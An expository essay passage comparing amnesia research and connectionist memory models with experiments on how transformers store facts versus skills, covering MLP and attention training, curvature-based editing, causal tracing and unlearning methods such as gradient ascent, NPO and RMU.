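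Even so, the model is a counterexample to premise 2a, the claim that no change to shared weights can remove one ability and leave another. But it separates old learning from new, while the comparison with language models requires a loss of facts that leaves dispositions intact. The model would lose a fear learned last week along with last week's facts, and keep a ten-year-old fact as reliably as a ten-year-old fear.

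### Weak traces that add up

A second argument in the chapter comes closer to that. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that in amnesia, each experience produces smaller effective changes to the connections, and that this matters much more for some kinds of learning than for others.

Their main example is an experiment by Neal Cohen, who had people move a lever until it hit a stop and later repeat the movement from memory. After every three movements, he also asked them to reproduce the average distance so far. Amnesic patients were poor at repeating a particular movement after a delay, but they reproduced the average as well as healthy people did. Their reproduced averages were 41.3 degrees in the blocks with long movements and 30.6 in the blocks with short movements, compared with 42.6 and 30.8 for the healthy group.

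A single weight is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that a weight *m* starts at zero and after each trial moves a fraction η of the way towards that trial's value, *x*:

*m* ← *m* + η(*x* − *m*)

After *n* trials, *m* will on average have covered a share 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ of the distance to the mean of the *x* values. If η is 0.5, it covers half the distance on the first trial. If η is 0.05, it covers only a twentieth on the first trial, but 95 per cent after 60 trials. If the values of *x* scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ, *m* eventually fluctuates around that mean with a standard deviation of σ√(η/(2 − η)), which is 0.58σ for the large step and 0.16σ for the small one. The large step makes *m* a worse estimate of the mean because *m* still reflects the last few trials, but a person needs that recent information to repeat the last movement.

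McClelland and Rumelhart obtained the same result with a network of 16 units. On each trial they presented a new distortion of one underlying pattern. The network responded strongly to the distortion it had just received when the step was large, but weakly when it was small. But after a few rounds, it responded to the underlying pattern about equally well at every step size, and slightly better at the smallest. They compared this with experiments by David Olton and his colleagues, in which rats with hippocampal damage could still slowly learn a turn that was always correct in a given maze, but failed at a turn that depended on what they had done on the previous trial.

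A taste or manner is an average of many similar experiences, so a single store that learns in small steps could acquire it while keeping almost nothing of the individual episodes or of a fact heard once. Language models are also trained in small steps over many examples, so one would expect them to learn a cautious manner more readily than they memorize the conversations that taught it.

Tasks on which amnesic patients show no deficit are harder to explain this way. H.M. learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs, without knowing he had ever seen it. In another experiment, patients learned to read mirror-reversed words and improved on new words as much as healthy people did. The patients learned at about the normal rate, whereas the network with a small step took longer to reach the normal level. McClelland and Rumelhart suggested that the delay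 might go unnoticed if a skill consists of many small skills, but they considered the question open.

They also considered the possibility that they were wrong and skills did have their own system. Large changes to connections suit storing particular experiences, and small changes suit gradually discovering what experiences share, so a brain might have reason to keep two mechanisms that change connections by different amounts. In 1986 they remained unconvinced that the brain needed both.

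### One weakened memory and two tests

Later modellers defended the single store by asking what different memory tests measure. In a common experiment, people study examples of an unfamiliar category, then judge either whether new items belong to it or which items they have already seen. Amnesic patients do well at judging category membership but badly at recognising items, and many psychologists concluded that the two judgements use different memory systems.

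Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, accounted for the results with one memory that stores every example. In models of this type, a person judges an item by its similarity to the stored examples, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = *e*^(−*c·d*)

Here *d* is how different two items are and *c* is the sensitivity of memory, which amnesia lowers. In an illustrative case with one stored example, an identical item is at distance 0, a new member of the category at distance 1 and an outsider at distance 5. With *c* at 2, the old item is 7.4 times as similar to the stored example as the new member is, and the new member is about 3,000 times as similar as the outsider. With *c* at 0.5, those ratios fall to 1.6 and 7.4. Lower sensitivity in this single memory therefore badly impairs recognition,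 because the old item is hard to tell from the new member, but leaves categorisation usable, because the new member is still easy to tell from the outsider.

Nosofsky and Zaki also produced the pattern in people without amnesia by testing them after various delays, which weaken memory. The scores closely matched those of earlier amnesic and healthy groups. *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, a later thesis that also uses a single-system model, reports a similar result from healthy people who had only a short time to study the items. The thesis also simulates dissociations between recognising items and identifying them from a brief flash.

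The hardest case for this account is a profoundly amnesic man known as E.P., who categorised almost normally but recognised items no better than chance. If his memory for the examples was that poor, it should not have been able to support categorisation either. However, experiments in *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* suggest that people can do well on such tests without having studied any examples, presumably because the test items themselves reveal the category. E.P.'s score might therefore not have depended on what he had studied.

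Another criticism, made in *Journey to the Center of the Category*, is that people often compare an item with the centre of the category, and that models based on stored examples fit the categorisation data poorly. This is a problem for Nosofsky and Zaki's model, but less of one for a network like McClelland and Rumelhart's, which extracts the centre of a category automatically and still has only one store.

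Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, simulated amnesia by lowering the learning rate (η in the earlier examples) of a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds part of its previous state back in. The task was artificial grammar learning, in which people study strings of letters such as VXVS and are then told that the strings follow rules. Amnesic patients can sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical almost as well as healthy people, but they are much worse at recognising the strings they studied.

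The network with the lowered rate gave the same results. Kinder and Shanks made the counterintuitive assumption that the two judgements are functionally identical, then ran two experiments that supported it. A slow learner can still pick up regularities that recur across many strings, while recognising a particular string benefits from details specific to it. The model also reproduced a dissociation between recognition and repetition priming, which is the improvement in identifying something encountered recently. Kinder and Shanks concluded that amnesia is a general memory deficit that only looks selective.

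Ritchie (2006), in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction*, objected that connectionist models can produce almost any pattern of scores if the modeller adjusts them enough, so a successful model should also imitate the cause of the deficit. Kinder and Shanks lowered the learning rate throughout the network, but the patients had local lesions. Of the 13 amnesic patients in the original grammar experiment, seven had confirmed or suspected damage to the hippocampus and six had damage to the diencephalon, a different region deep in the brain. Kinder and Shanks said that deleting part of the network had similar effects but did not report those results.

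The gamma model offers a possible explanation for how a local lesion could have a global effect: the damaged structure normally supplies a substance that all connections need in order to learn. This explanation depends on whether such a substance exists.

A single system can explain a large deficit on one test and a small one on another, contrary to another of Ritchie's arguments. As the example with *c* shows, a memory that has become less precise may still be precise enough for the easier of two comparisons. More recent work has tested predictions made in advance, as well as fitting old results. In *A single-system model predicts recognition memory and repetition priming in amnesia*, patients identified fragmented pictures of objects and judged whether they had seen each object before. The model correctly predicted that the patients would be impaired at priming as well as recognition, whereas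 the usual two-system account holds that amnesia spares priming.

### Double dissociations in one network

All of these models weaken memory by lowering some setting. This can explain why one ability suffers more than another, but it does not easily explain a double dissociation, such as the one between two patients with reading disorders. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

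Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined how damage to a single network could produce a double dissociation. The network, which Plaut had built with Tim Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of ten units in between. It also had "clean-up" units, which took an approximate meaning and pushed it towards the nearest one the network had learned.

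Cutting connections between the letters and the next layer mainly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words. This happened because Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning, on the assumption that a word like "dog" brings more to mind than a word like "fact". The clean-up units could use these extra features, so concrete words came to rely on them, while abstract words depended more on a good signal from the letters.

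Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. Crude cutting in one place could still harm one kind more than the other, because abilities can depend unequally on components they share. The network was therefore not a pure case of separable directions either.

Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the argument is largely about the word "module", since the two places where Plaut cut the network clearly have different functions. In simulations with Nick Chater, Bullinaria removed connections or units at random throughout large networks and found only single dissociations. The damaged networks lost exceptions first and kept items that followed a general rule. Double dissociations did appear in small networks, where one unit can matter so much to one item that it acts as a module, but they disappeared as the networks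 grew. Bullinaria allows one exception, which is that damage throughout a large network can produce a genuine double dissociation between irregular items that appeared often in training and regular items that appeared rarely.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler design than Plaut's, with no intermediate layers. One set of connections ran from letters to meanings and another linked the meaning units to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each network and randomly deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections in one set. This gave them 100 simulated patients for each site and level of damage.

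After damage to the connections between letters and meanings, most of these simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words. Both patterns occurred at every level of damage, so random damage to a single set of connections produced a double dissociation. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. Random damage can therefore imitate real patients to some extent, although the two-weight network suggested it could not. However, the damage impaired both kinds of word, and the dissociation was only a difference in how much.

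Such results could be statistical artifacts. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single network whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers examine many patients and publish the most striking cases, they will find people at both ends whether or not there are two systems. Plaut also found that equal-sized lesions to the same network had different effects, and warned against relying on single cases.

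The warning about chance variation between lesions applies to Bechara's three patients, but such variation mostly produces differences of degree, and each patient completely lacked at least one kind of learning. Knowlton's comparison is less vulnerable to chance because averaging over a group removes most of the effect of variation between individual lesions.

Chater concludes that double dissociation is not generally a reliable way to discover how the mind is organised, and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence. The same reasoning counts against the objection from shared weights, since one of two abilities in a single network can fail without the other.

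### Why a brain might need two learners

The best argument for two memory systems comes from research on neural networks rather than from patients' scores. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that standard networks can lose much of what they learned earlier when they are trained on new material alone. They called this catastrophic interference and concluded that such networks were bad models of memory for events.

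*Role of the Hippocampus In Learning and Memory* (McClelland, 1996) demonstrates the effect with a network that David Rumelhart designed to learn facts about plants and animals. After the network had learned facts such as that robins fly and fish swim, McClelland and his colleagues taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to give wrong answers about other things, attributing swimming to all the animals and even to some plants. When they mixed the penguin in with the original facts, it learned more slowly but lost little of its old knowledge.

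A network with three weights is enough to show why. The weights connect "is a bird", "is a robin" and "is a penguin" to "flies". The answer for each animal is the sum of the bird weight and the animal's own weight, and should be 1 for the robin and 0 for the penguin. All the weights start at zero, and training changes the weights in use by equal small steps.

| Training so far | Bird | Robin | Penguin | Robin flies | Penguin flies |
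|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then penguin alone | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Or penguin and robin mixed | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

Training on the penguin alone lowers the shared "bird" weight, which makes the network less accurate about the robin. Mixed training also lowers that weight but raises the robin's own weight to compensate. The three weights can hold both facts, so the damage comes from how the network learns the second one.

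The objection is plausible partly because of interference. Training aimed at one fact can disturb others that depend on the same weights, and it might disturb a disposition in the same way. But the last row shows that training can avoid this if it also protects what should stay.

In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this result to build a theory of the brain now called complementary learning systems. To discover the general structure of a subject, a network has to learn slowly from many kinds of examples mixed together. But a person also needs to remember a new colleague's name after one introduction. The same connections cannot easily do both, so in this theory the hippocampus stores particular episodes quickly and the cortex learns in small steps. The hippocampus then replays its memories to the cortex gradually, mixed with other experiences, so that the cortex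 can absorb them without losing what it has already learned.

On this theory, old memories survive hippocampal damage because the cortex has already absorbed them. McClelland describes a simulation of an experiment in which monkeys learned 20 pairs of objects at each of five times, from 16 weeks to 2 weeks before surgery. Monkeys that lost the hippocampus did worse on pairs learned two to four weeks before surgery than on pairs learned 12 to 16 weeks before. The simulation used a slow cortical network and, in place of a hippocampal network, a simple formula for how fast traces fade and how often they are replayed. Gamma accounts for the same kind of gradient with one store, so the gradient alone does not favour either theory. The reason to favour two learners is that interference is a problem for any system that has to learn fast and keep its general knowledge.

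If McClelland and his colleagues are right, the brain does have the two memory stores described in the objection. But a patient who has lost the fast store still has the slow-learning one in the cortex, which holds old facts, general knowledge and some skills together. Such a patient would then be more like a language model than a healthy person is.

### What the models leave out about fear

These models do not explain conditioned fear well. A general weakening of memory, through lower gamma or smaller learning steps, cannot explain why Bechara's patient with amygdala damage learned the facts but not the fear. It also does not easily explain how the patient with hippocampal damage acquired the fear in a brief experiment, or how Claparède's patient learned from a single pinprick, since learning in small steps takes many repetitions.

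The theory of complementary learning systems has trouble with the same cases. It assigns fast learning to the hippocampus, yet Raybuck and Lattal's mice could learn a simple fear from a single pairing even when the hippocampus was silenced. McClelland does cite evidence from fear learning, in which rats that had experienced a tone and a foot shock in unfamiliar surroundings lost their fear if the hippocampus was damaged soon afterwards, but kept it if the damage came later. However, he uses this result to show that recent memories are vulnerable, and his theory doesn't separately explain how the amygdala learns.

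One way to defend the single store is to argue that the patients' fear came with knowledge. Ritchie reports that David Shanks and Mark St John made this argument in 1994. They suggested that an amnesic patient who sweats at a tone may have forgotten the experiment but still be able to say that the tone precedes a shock. That may be true of some patients, since some people with damage confined to the hippocampus learn new facts. Ritchie replies that others, whose damage extends further, learn hardly any. Bechara's questioning also rules out this defence for the patient with hippocampal damage.

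Plaut's kind of network could probably reproduce Bechara's results if it had one output for sweating and another for verbal report, each depending mainly on a different set of connections. The more completely the two lesions separated the outputs, the closer the network would come to having a separate part for each. For conditioned fear, premise 1 is therefore still the simplest explanation, even though a double dissociation does not prove it.

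## Facts and skills inside one transformer

Plaut and Shallice decided in advance which units of their network stood for letters and which for meanings. A language model's designers choose the shapes of its weight tables, but training sets the values, and nobody assigns facts or skills to particular weights. Experimenters therefore have to find out afterwards whether a transformer's facts and skills depend on separate parts, on separable directions in the same weights, or on nearly the same combinations of weights, as the objection requires.

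### MLP layers as a store of facts

The view that MLP layers hold most facts rests partly on experiments that stop some weights from learning. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random pairings of keys with numbers, which can only be memorised. When all weights could learn, the network stored 2.98 bits per trainable weight. When they froze the QK projections at their random starting values, it stored 2.25, and when they froze the MLP layers, it stored 1.13. The full network stored the most, and Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers and attention work together to memorise.

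*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test on a partly trained language model. With its attention weights frozen, the model could still memorise stretches of about 40 tokens if it was trained on them often enough. That was about 80 per cent of what it memorised when all its weights could change. The attention it had learned from ordinary text was apparently good enough for memorising new text.

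In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random sequences of ones and zeros, saved a copy of its weights, and trained the network on new sequences until it had lost the old ones. They then combined the saved MLP weights with the newer attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. The saved MLP weights must have held information about the old sequences that the attention weights could still partly use after training on the new ones.

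Skills seem to depend more on attention. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, can remove specific capabilities. But none of these experiments tested what happens to a model's facts when it learns a skill.

### Training one kind of module at a time

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, with a design taken from research on patients, including Knowlton's comparison of amnesia with Parkinson's disease. They gave a transformer with 25 million weights one task that required memory for facts and one that required a procedure.

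For the memory task, it had to learn 196,000 sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Guessing one such token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information. If the network gives the correct token a probability of one half, only one bit is missing, so it has memorised the other ten. For a whole sequence, where *p* is the probability of each correct token after the first,

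memorised bits = 63 × 11 + Σ log₂ *p*

A perfectly memorised sequence counts for 693 bits, and one on which the network does worse than guessing counts for zero.

The procedure was breadth-first search, which explores a graph, or network of linked points, by checking all the nearest points before moving further out. Each prompt described a new graph of 32 points, and the transformer had to write out every step of the search in the right order. After training on both tasks together, it solved 93 per cent of graphs it had never seen and stored 3.6 bits per weight, which matches an earlier estimate of how much a transformer can store. The sequences contained about one and a half times that much information.

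Peng and colleagues then trained copies of this network further, allowing only one kind of module to change in each. Some copies learned depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. Others memorised new random sequences. The MLP layers had 15.7 million weights, while the QK and VO projections had 4.2 million each, so the researchers also tried two restricted forms of MLP training with about 4.2 million adjustable weights. They either trained a random subset of the MLP channels or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

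| Weights trained | Graphs solved by the new procedure | New sequences, bits per trained weight | Old sequences kept after learning the new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 91% | 1.54 | 54% |
| VO | 91% | 2.30 | 19% |
| MLP, all | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% |
| MLP, random subset | 86% | 2.70 | 39% |
| MLP, LoRA | 86% | 2.60 | 26% |

Attention projections learned the procedure best, and MLP layers learned sequences best. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, and it is one in the sense that each kind of module was better at a different task. But it is much milder than the one seen in patients, because either kind of module can do both tasks. Knowlton's Parkinson's patients failed to learn the weather task at all, whereas MLP layers trained alone came within a point of attention on the new search. That gap grew to about five points only when both had the same number of trainable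 weights. VO projections also stored new sequences fairly well.

The last column shows that training VO made more of the old sequences unavailable than any kind of MLP training did. This is harder to reconcile with a simple division of labour, because if MLP layers hold the sequences, we would expect training the attention projections to do little harm. The model learned the new search equally well with QK or VO training, but VO training preserved only about a third as much of the old memory as QK training did.

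Memorising new sequences also damaged the old procedure. None of the copies could complete a breadth-first search afterwards, since a single wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. When the experimenters supplied the correct steps so far and asked only for the next token, the copies with trained MLP layers were right about half the time. The copy with trained QK projections was right 23 per cent of the time, and the one with trained VO projections almost never. The same general pattern appeared when the original sequences took up only half of the network's estimated capacity, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain it.

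### Why VO training loses sequences it does not store

The VO projections had about a sixth of the network's weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, they could hardly have stored four-fifths of what the network had memorized, and VO training changed no other weights. Most of the missing sequences must therefore have depended on unchanged weights, which suggests that the network had lost access to those sequences.

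Peng and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call reset and recovery. They took a network trained only on random sequences, replaced the weights of one module with random values, and retrained the whole network on 10 per cent of the sequences. Then they tested it on the remaining 90 per cent. Because the sequences are random, retraining on some of them gives no information about the others. Any of the remaining sequences that the network recovers must therefore have survived in the modules they did not reset.

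After the researchers reset the MLP layers of a lightly loaded network, practice on a few sequences brought back none of the unpractised ones. It brought back 42 per cent after they reset QK and 35 per cent after they reset VO. Training had put the sequences in the MLP layers even though the QK or VO projections alone had room for all of them. Practice could apparently restore the network's ability to read sequences stored in the MLP layers, but could not restore the unpractised sequences once those layers were reset.

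The evidence is much weaker for fuller networks. When the sequences took up three-quarters of the MLP layers' capacity, recovery after a QK or VO reset was only 3 to 5 per cent, and at the load used in the main experiment it was below 2 per cent. Peng and colleagues think that access to a larger store is harder to recover. At the heaviest load, 0.26 per cent of the material also came back after an MLP reset, which suggests that attention had stored some of the overflow.

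For breadth-first search, they reset a module and measured how quickly the network relearned the procedure. It relearned fastest when they reset the MLP layers, more slowly when they reset the VO or QK attention weights, and most slowly when they reset all the attention weights. This fits the idea that the procedure depends mainly on attention.

The most useful result for judging the VO losses comes from a small change to the main experiment. Peng and colleagues mixed 1 per cent of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search. The network learned the search about as well as before, but kept far more of the old material:

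| Weights trained | Kept without replay | Kept with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| QK | 54% | 80% |
| VO | 19% | 76% |
| MLP | 28% | 56% |

Replaying one sequence in a hundred penalises changes that would make all the stored sequences unreadable, though it cannot teach the network the other ninety-nine. The penguin network in the previous section benefited from mixed training in a similar way, but there the experimenters mixed in all the original facts. VO training gained most from replay, as one would expect if it had mainly disrupted a means of access that all the sequences share.

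The evidence for this inference is indirect, because replay prevented a loss here rather than restoring sequences the network had already lost. With replay, the network also kept twice as much after MLP training, so some of that damage was avoidable too. Still, this result, the reset test and the small size of VO together make lost access the most likely explanation for most of the VO losses. An experimenter who looked only at the network's answers would have concluded that it had forgotten four-fifths of what it knew.

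### The same test on a language model

Peng and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. This time the procedures were practical tasks, such as predicting the output of a short program. To measure forgetting, they asked the model general-knowledge questions again that it had answered correctly before the training. In a separate run, they taught it roughly 15,000 new facts.

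| Weights trained | Programs predicted correctly | Old facts kept after program training | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| VO | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

Attention again learned the procedure better and MLP layers learned facts better, this time by a wide margin. QK training again did the least harm to old facts. But MLP training did more harm than VO training, the reverse of the result in the small network. Peng and colleagues suggest that practical tasks use some general knowledge, and that this would protect access to stored facts much as replay did.

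The number of weights trained may also explain some of the difference in learning new facts and some of the damage from MLP training. This model has more than ten times as many weights in its MLP layers as in its QK projections, and the experimenters matched these numbers in the small network but not here.

One of the procedures is more like a disposition than the others. The model learned to answer from a passage in the prompt even when the passage contradicted what it had learned earlier, which is a standing tendency to rely on one source over another. When the experimenters later trained the model's MLP layers on new facts, it kept most of its other skills, but this tendency weakened. They suggest that the new facts strengthened the stored knowledge that the passage was supposed to override. If so, the training weakened the tendency without having to overwrite it.

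### Directions that few texts use

Peng and colleagues treated each kind of module as a unit. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used loss curvature to look for separable directions inside the MLP layers.

Training leaves a model's weights near the bottom of a valley, where any small change raises the loss. For a step of size ε in a given direction, the rise is roughly

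ΔL ≈ ½ · *h* · ε²

where *h* is the curvature in that direction. The loss climbs quickly if *h* is large and barely changes if *h* is close to zero.

If a model has memorized a passage, a slight change to the relevant weights spoils its recitation, so the curvature measured on that passage alone is high. According to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), researchers have proposed using this to find mislabelled training examples. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many texts, which makes it low for directions that matter to only one passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for every passage. The first averages 0.05 and the second averages 2. Goodfire, the company where the team works, explains in *Understanding Memorization via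 Loss Curvature* that the flat directions are the ones that matter to very few examples.

A real model has too many weights for anyone to compute the curvature in every direction, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix, or table of weights, K-FAC finds the main directions among the matrix's inputs and the main directions in which a change to its output would affect the loss. Each direction has a strength. Pairing an output direction with an input direction gives a component of the matrix, whose curvature is approximately the product of the two strengths.

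A made-up matrix with four weights shows how the edit works. Its rows are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so it turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2). In this example, most texts produce inputs along (1, 1), with strength 9, and only a memorised passage relies on inputs along (1, −1), with strength 1. The corresponding output directions have strengths 4 and 1.

| Output direction | Input direction | Curvature | Amount in the matrix |
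|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 × 9 = 36 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |

The amounts assume that every direction has length one. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they add up to a chosen share of the total, here 60 per cent of 50, or 30. The top component is enough because it contributes 36. Setting the others to zero leaves a matrix whose rows are both (2, 2). This matrix still turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), but now turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the edit has removed what the network used for the memorised passage and left ordinary text unaffected.

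All four weights have changed, and none of them was used only for the passage. In the two-weight network at the start, someone had to choose the selective edit by hand, but here the statistics of the text determine which direction to remove.

Merullo and colleagues made this edit to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They collected statistics from about 20 million tokens and edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three neighbouring layers. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word; afterwards, it completed 3.4 per cent. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. They then gave it a range of standard tests.

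| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| General knowledge from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

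On TriviaQA, the edited model lost 13 points when it had to answer from memory and four when it could look up the answer, so most of the loss was in factual recall, not in the ability to understand or answer a question.

### Rare facts, sums and widely used skills

The drop in arithmetic does not fit a division between facts and skills. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the edit damaged a precise method of calculation that few texts use.

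The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model's accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent of its original value, while its accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. By a rough measure of frequency, common facts survived better than rare ones. The edit seems to do more damage to what the model uses for only a few texts, which includes most facts, than to what it uses for many.

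Taken alone, these results are a single dissociation, which could arise just because factual recall is more fragile than reasoning. A comparison in the same paper makes this explanation less likely. Merullo and colleagues also tried Balanced Subnet, an existing method that finds and switches off individual MLP weights involved in memorised passages. It lowered the model's PopQA score by only about three points, while the curvature edit lowered it by 21. But on a test of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, Balanced Subnet lowered the score by nearly 18 points and the curvature edit by less than one. Two ways of changing MLP weights therefore produced opposite patterns of loss. The comparison is imperfect because the Balanced Subnet model sometimes got stuck repeating a single word, which could lower its score on a task it was still able to do.

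In defence of the objection, reasoning may have survived partly because it depends on attention, which the edit left alone. But ordinary text also passes through the MLP layers, and the team measured which directions it used there. At one layer, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the input directions 23 per cent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorised passages did. The same weights handled both kinds of text, but each kind activated some directions more strongly than the other did. These measurements are better evidence for separable directions than the test scores are.

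Both experiments compare facts with skills and don't measure preferences, values or anything like affect, so they don't show whether a model could keep a disposition after losing the facts behind it.

The curvature result suggests that a general habit of caution, which affects many replies, might depend on directions with high average curvature and survive the edit. A preference for one obscure brand would be more like the name of a chief executive, and might not survive. But this prediction depends on which texts the experimenter averages over. Merullo and colleagues averaged over the kind of text that developers pretrain models on, whereas a chatbot's manner comes largely from fine-tuning on conversations. A manner that matters in every conversation might therefore still have low average curvature on a sample of web pages.

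### Where a fact is and where an edit works

A successful edit does not necessarily show where the model keeps the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason for caution in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which examined causal tracing, a method that earlier researchers had used to locate facts in MLP layers.

Causal tracing starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "the Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Next, the experimenter runs the noisy prompt again but restores the original values at one place in the network. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, information about the answer was passing through that place.

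On average, this method pointed to MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Researchers used that finding to design ROME, which rewrites a single fact by changing one MLP matrix. Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts known to GPT-J and found that the tracing result for an individual fact did not predict how well the fact could be edited. At the layer where ROME normally works, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing was almost as uninformative about erasing facts as about replacing them.

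They proposed that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit can then override a fact from a layer that never held it, because later layers build on the output of earlier ones. The curvature edit might likewise have blocked facts on their way to the output instead of removing them from storage. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely. This criticism applies less to the reset test in Peng and colleagues, because it measures what survives elsewhere after a module is gone.

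In later work, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the usual MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall in Qwen models. This may not contradict the Qwen results in Peng and colleagues, where MLP layers learned new facts far better and training them did the most damage to old ones, because the two studies used models of different sizes and measured different things. Choe and colleagues measured which activity the model needs while it answers, and attention could be essential for that even if MLP weights stored most of the information.

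The mismatch between tracing and editing is not universal. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Three methods of locating facts all identified early-to-middle MLP layers. In one model, LLaDA, the layers that mattered most for recall were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the match was weaker in another model, Dream.

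Where a fact is stored matters less to the objection than whether someone can change it without changing a disposition. Location matters mainly to the claim that transformers have separate parts for different kinds of knowledge, and an experiment that fixed the location in advance counts against any strict version of that claim. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught language models the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, picked at random from both attention and MLP layers. The models still learned many of the details. A transformer may normally store facts mainly in MLP layers, as the reset test suggests, but it can store them in randomly chosen weights across both kinds of layer if training can change only those weights.

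Boglioni and colleagues knew where the details were, so they could check whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They used a score where 1 is perfect targeting and 0.5 is chance. The method that best suppressed the invented people's email addresses scored 0.515. A simpler method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses resurfaced after further training. A model can therefore stop giving out a fact after an edit that targeted the weights holding it barely better than chance.

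## Unlearning, relearning and whether a lost fact is erased

Boglioni and colleagues' models stopped giving out email addresses that were probably still in the weights. This complicates any experiment that tries to remove a fact from a model and checks whether a disposition survives, because the disposition may still depend on a fact that the model holds but cannot produce.

### Three ways of unlearning a fact

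Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge or behaviour. Developers want it for private data, copyrighted text and dangerous information. Training a new model without the material would be the surest method, but that costs too much for a large model, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to alter the existing one.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards, moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on a passage:

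*w* ← *w* + η · ∂L/∂*w*

The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right token, and it has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when *p* is one half, 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred and 13.8 when *p* is one in a million. The method therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the passage, which usually harms other abilities that depend on those weights.

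A gentler approach trains the model to prefer other answers. In refusal tuning, the preferred answer is one such as "I don't know". Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answer as one that a user has rejected, without supplying a replacement. NPO changes the weights less and less as the probability of that answer falls below its level in the original model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. RMU trains the model to produce activations that point in a random direction when it reads text on the unwanted subject, and to keep its activations as they were on other text.

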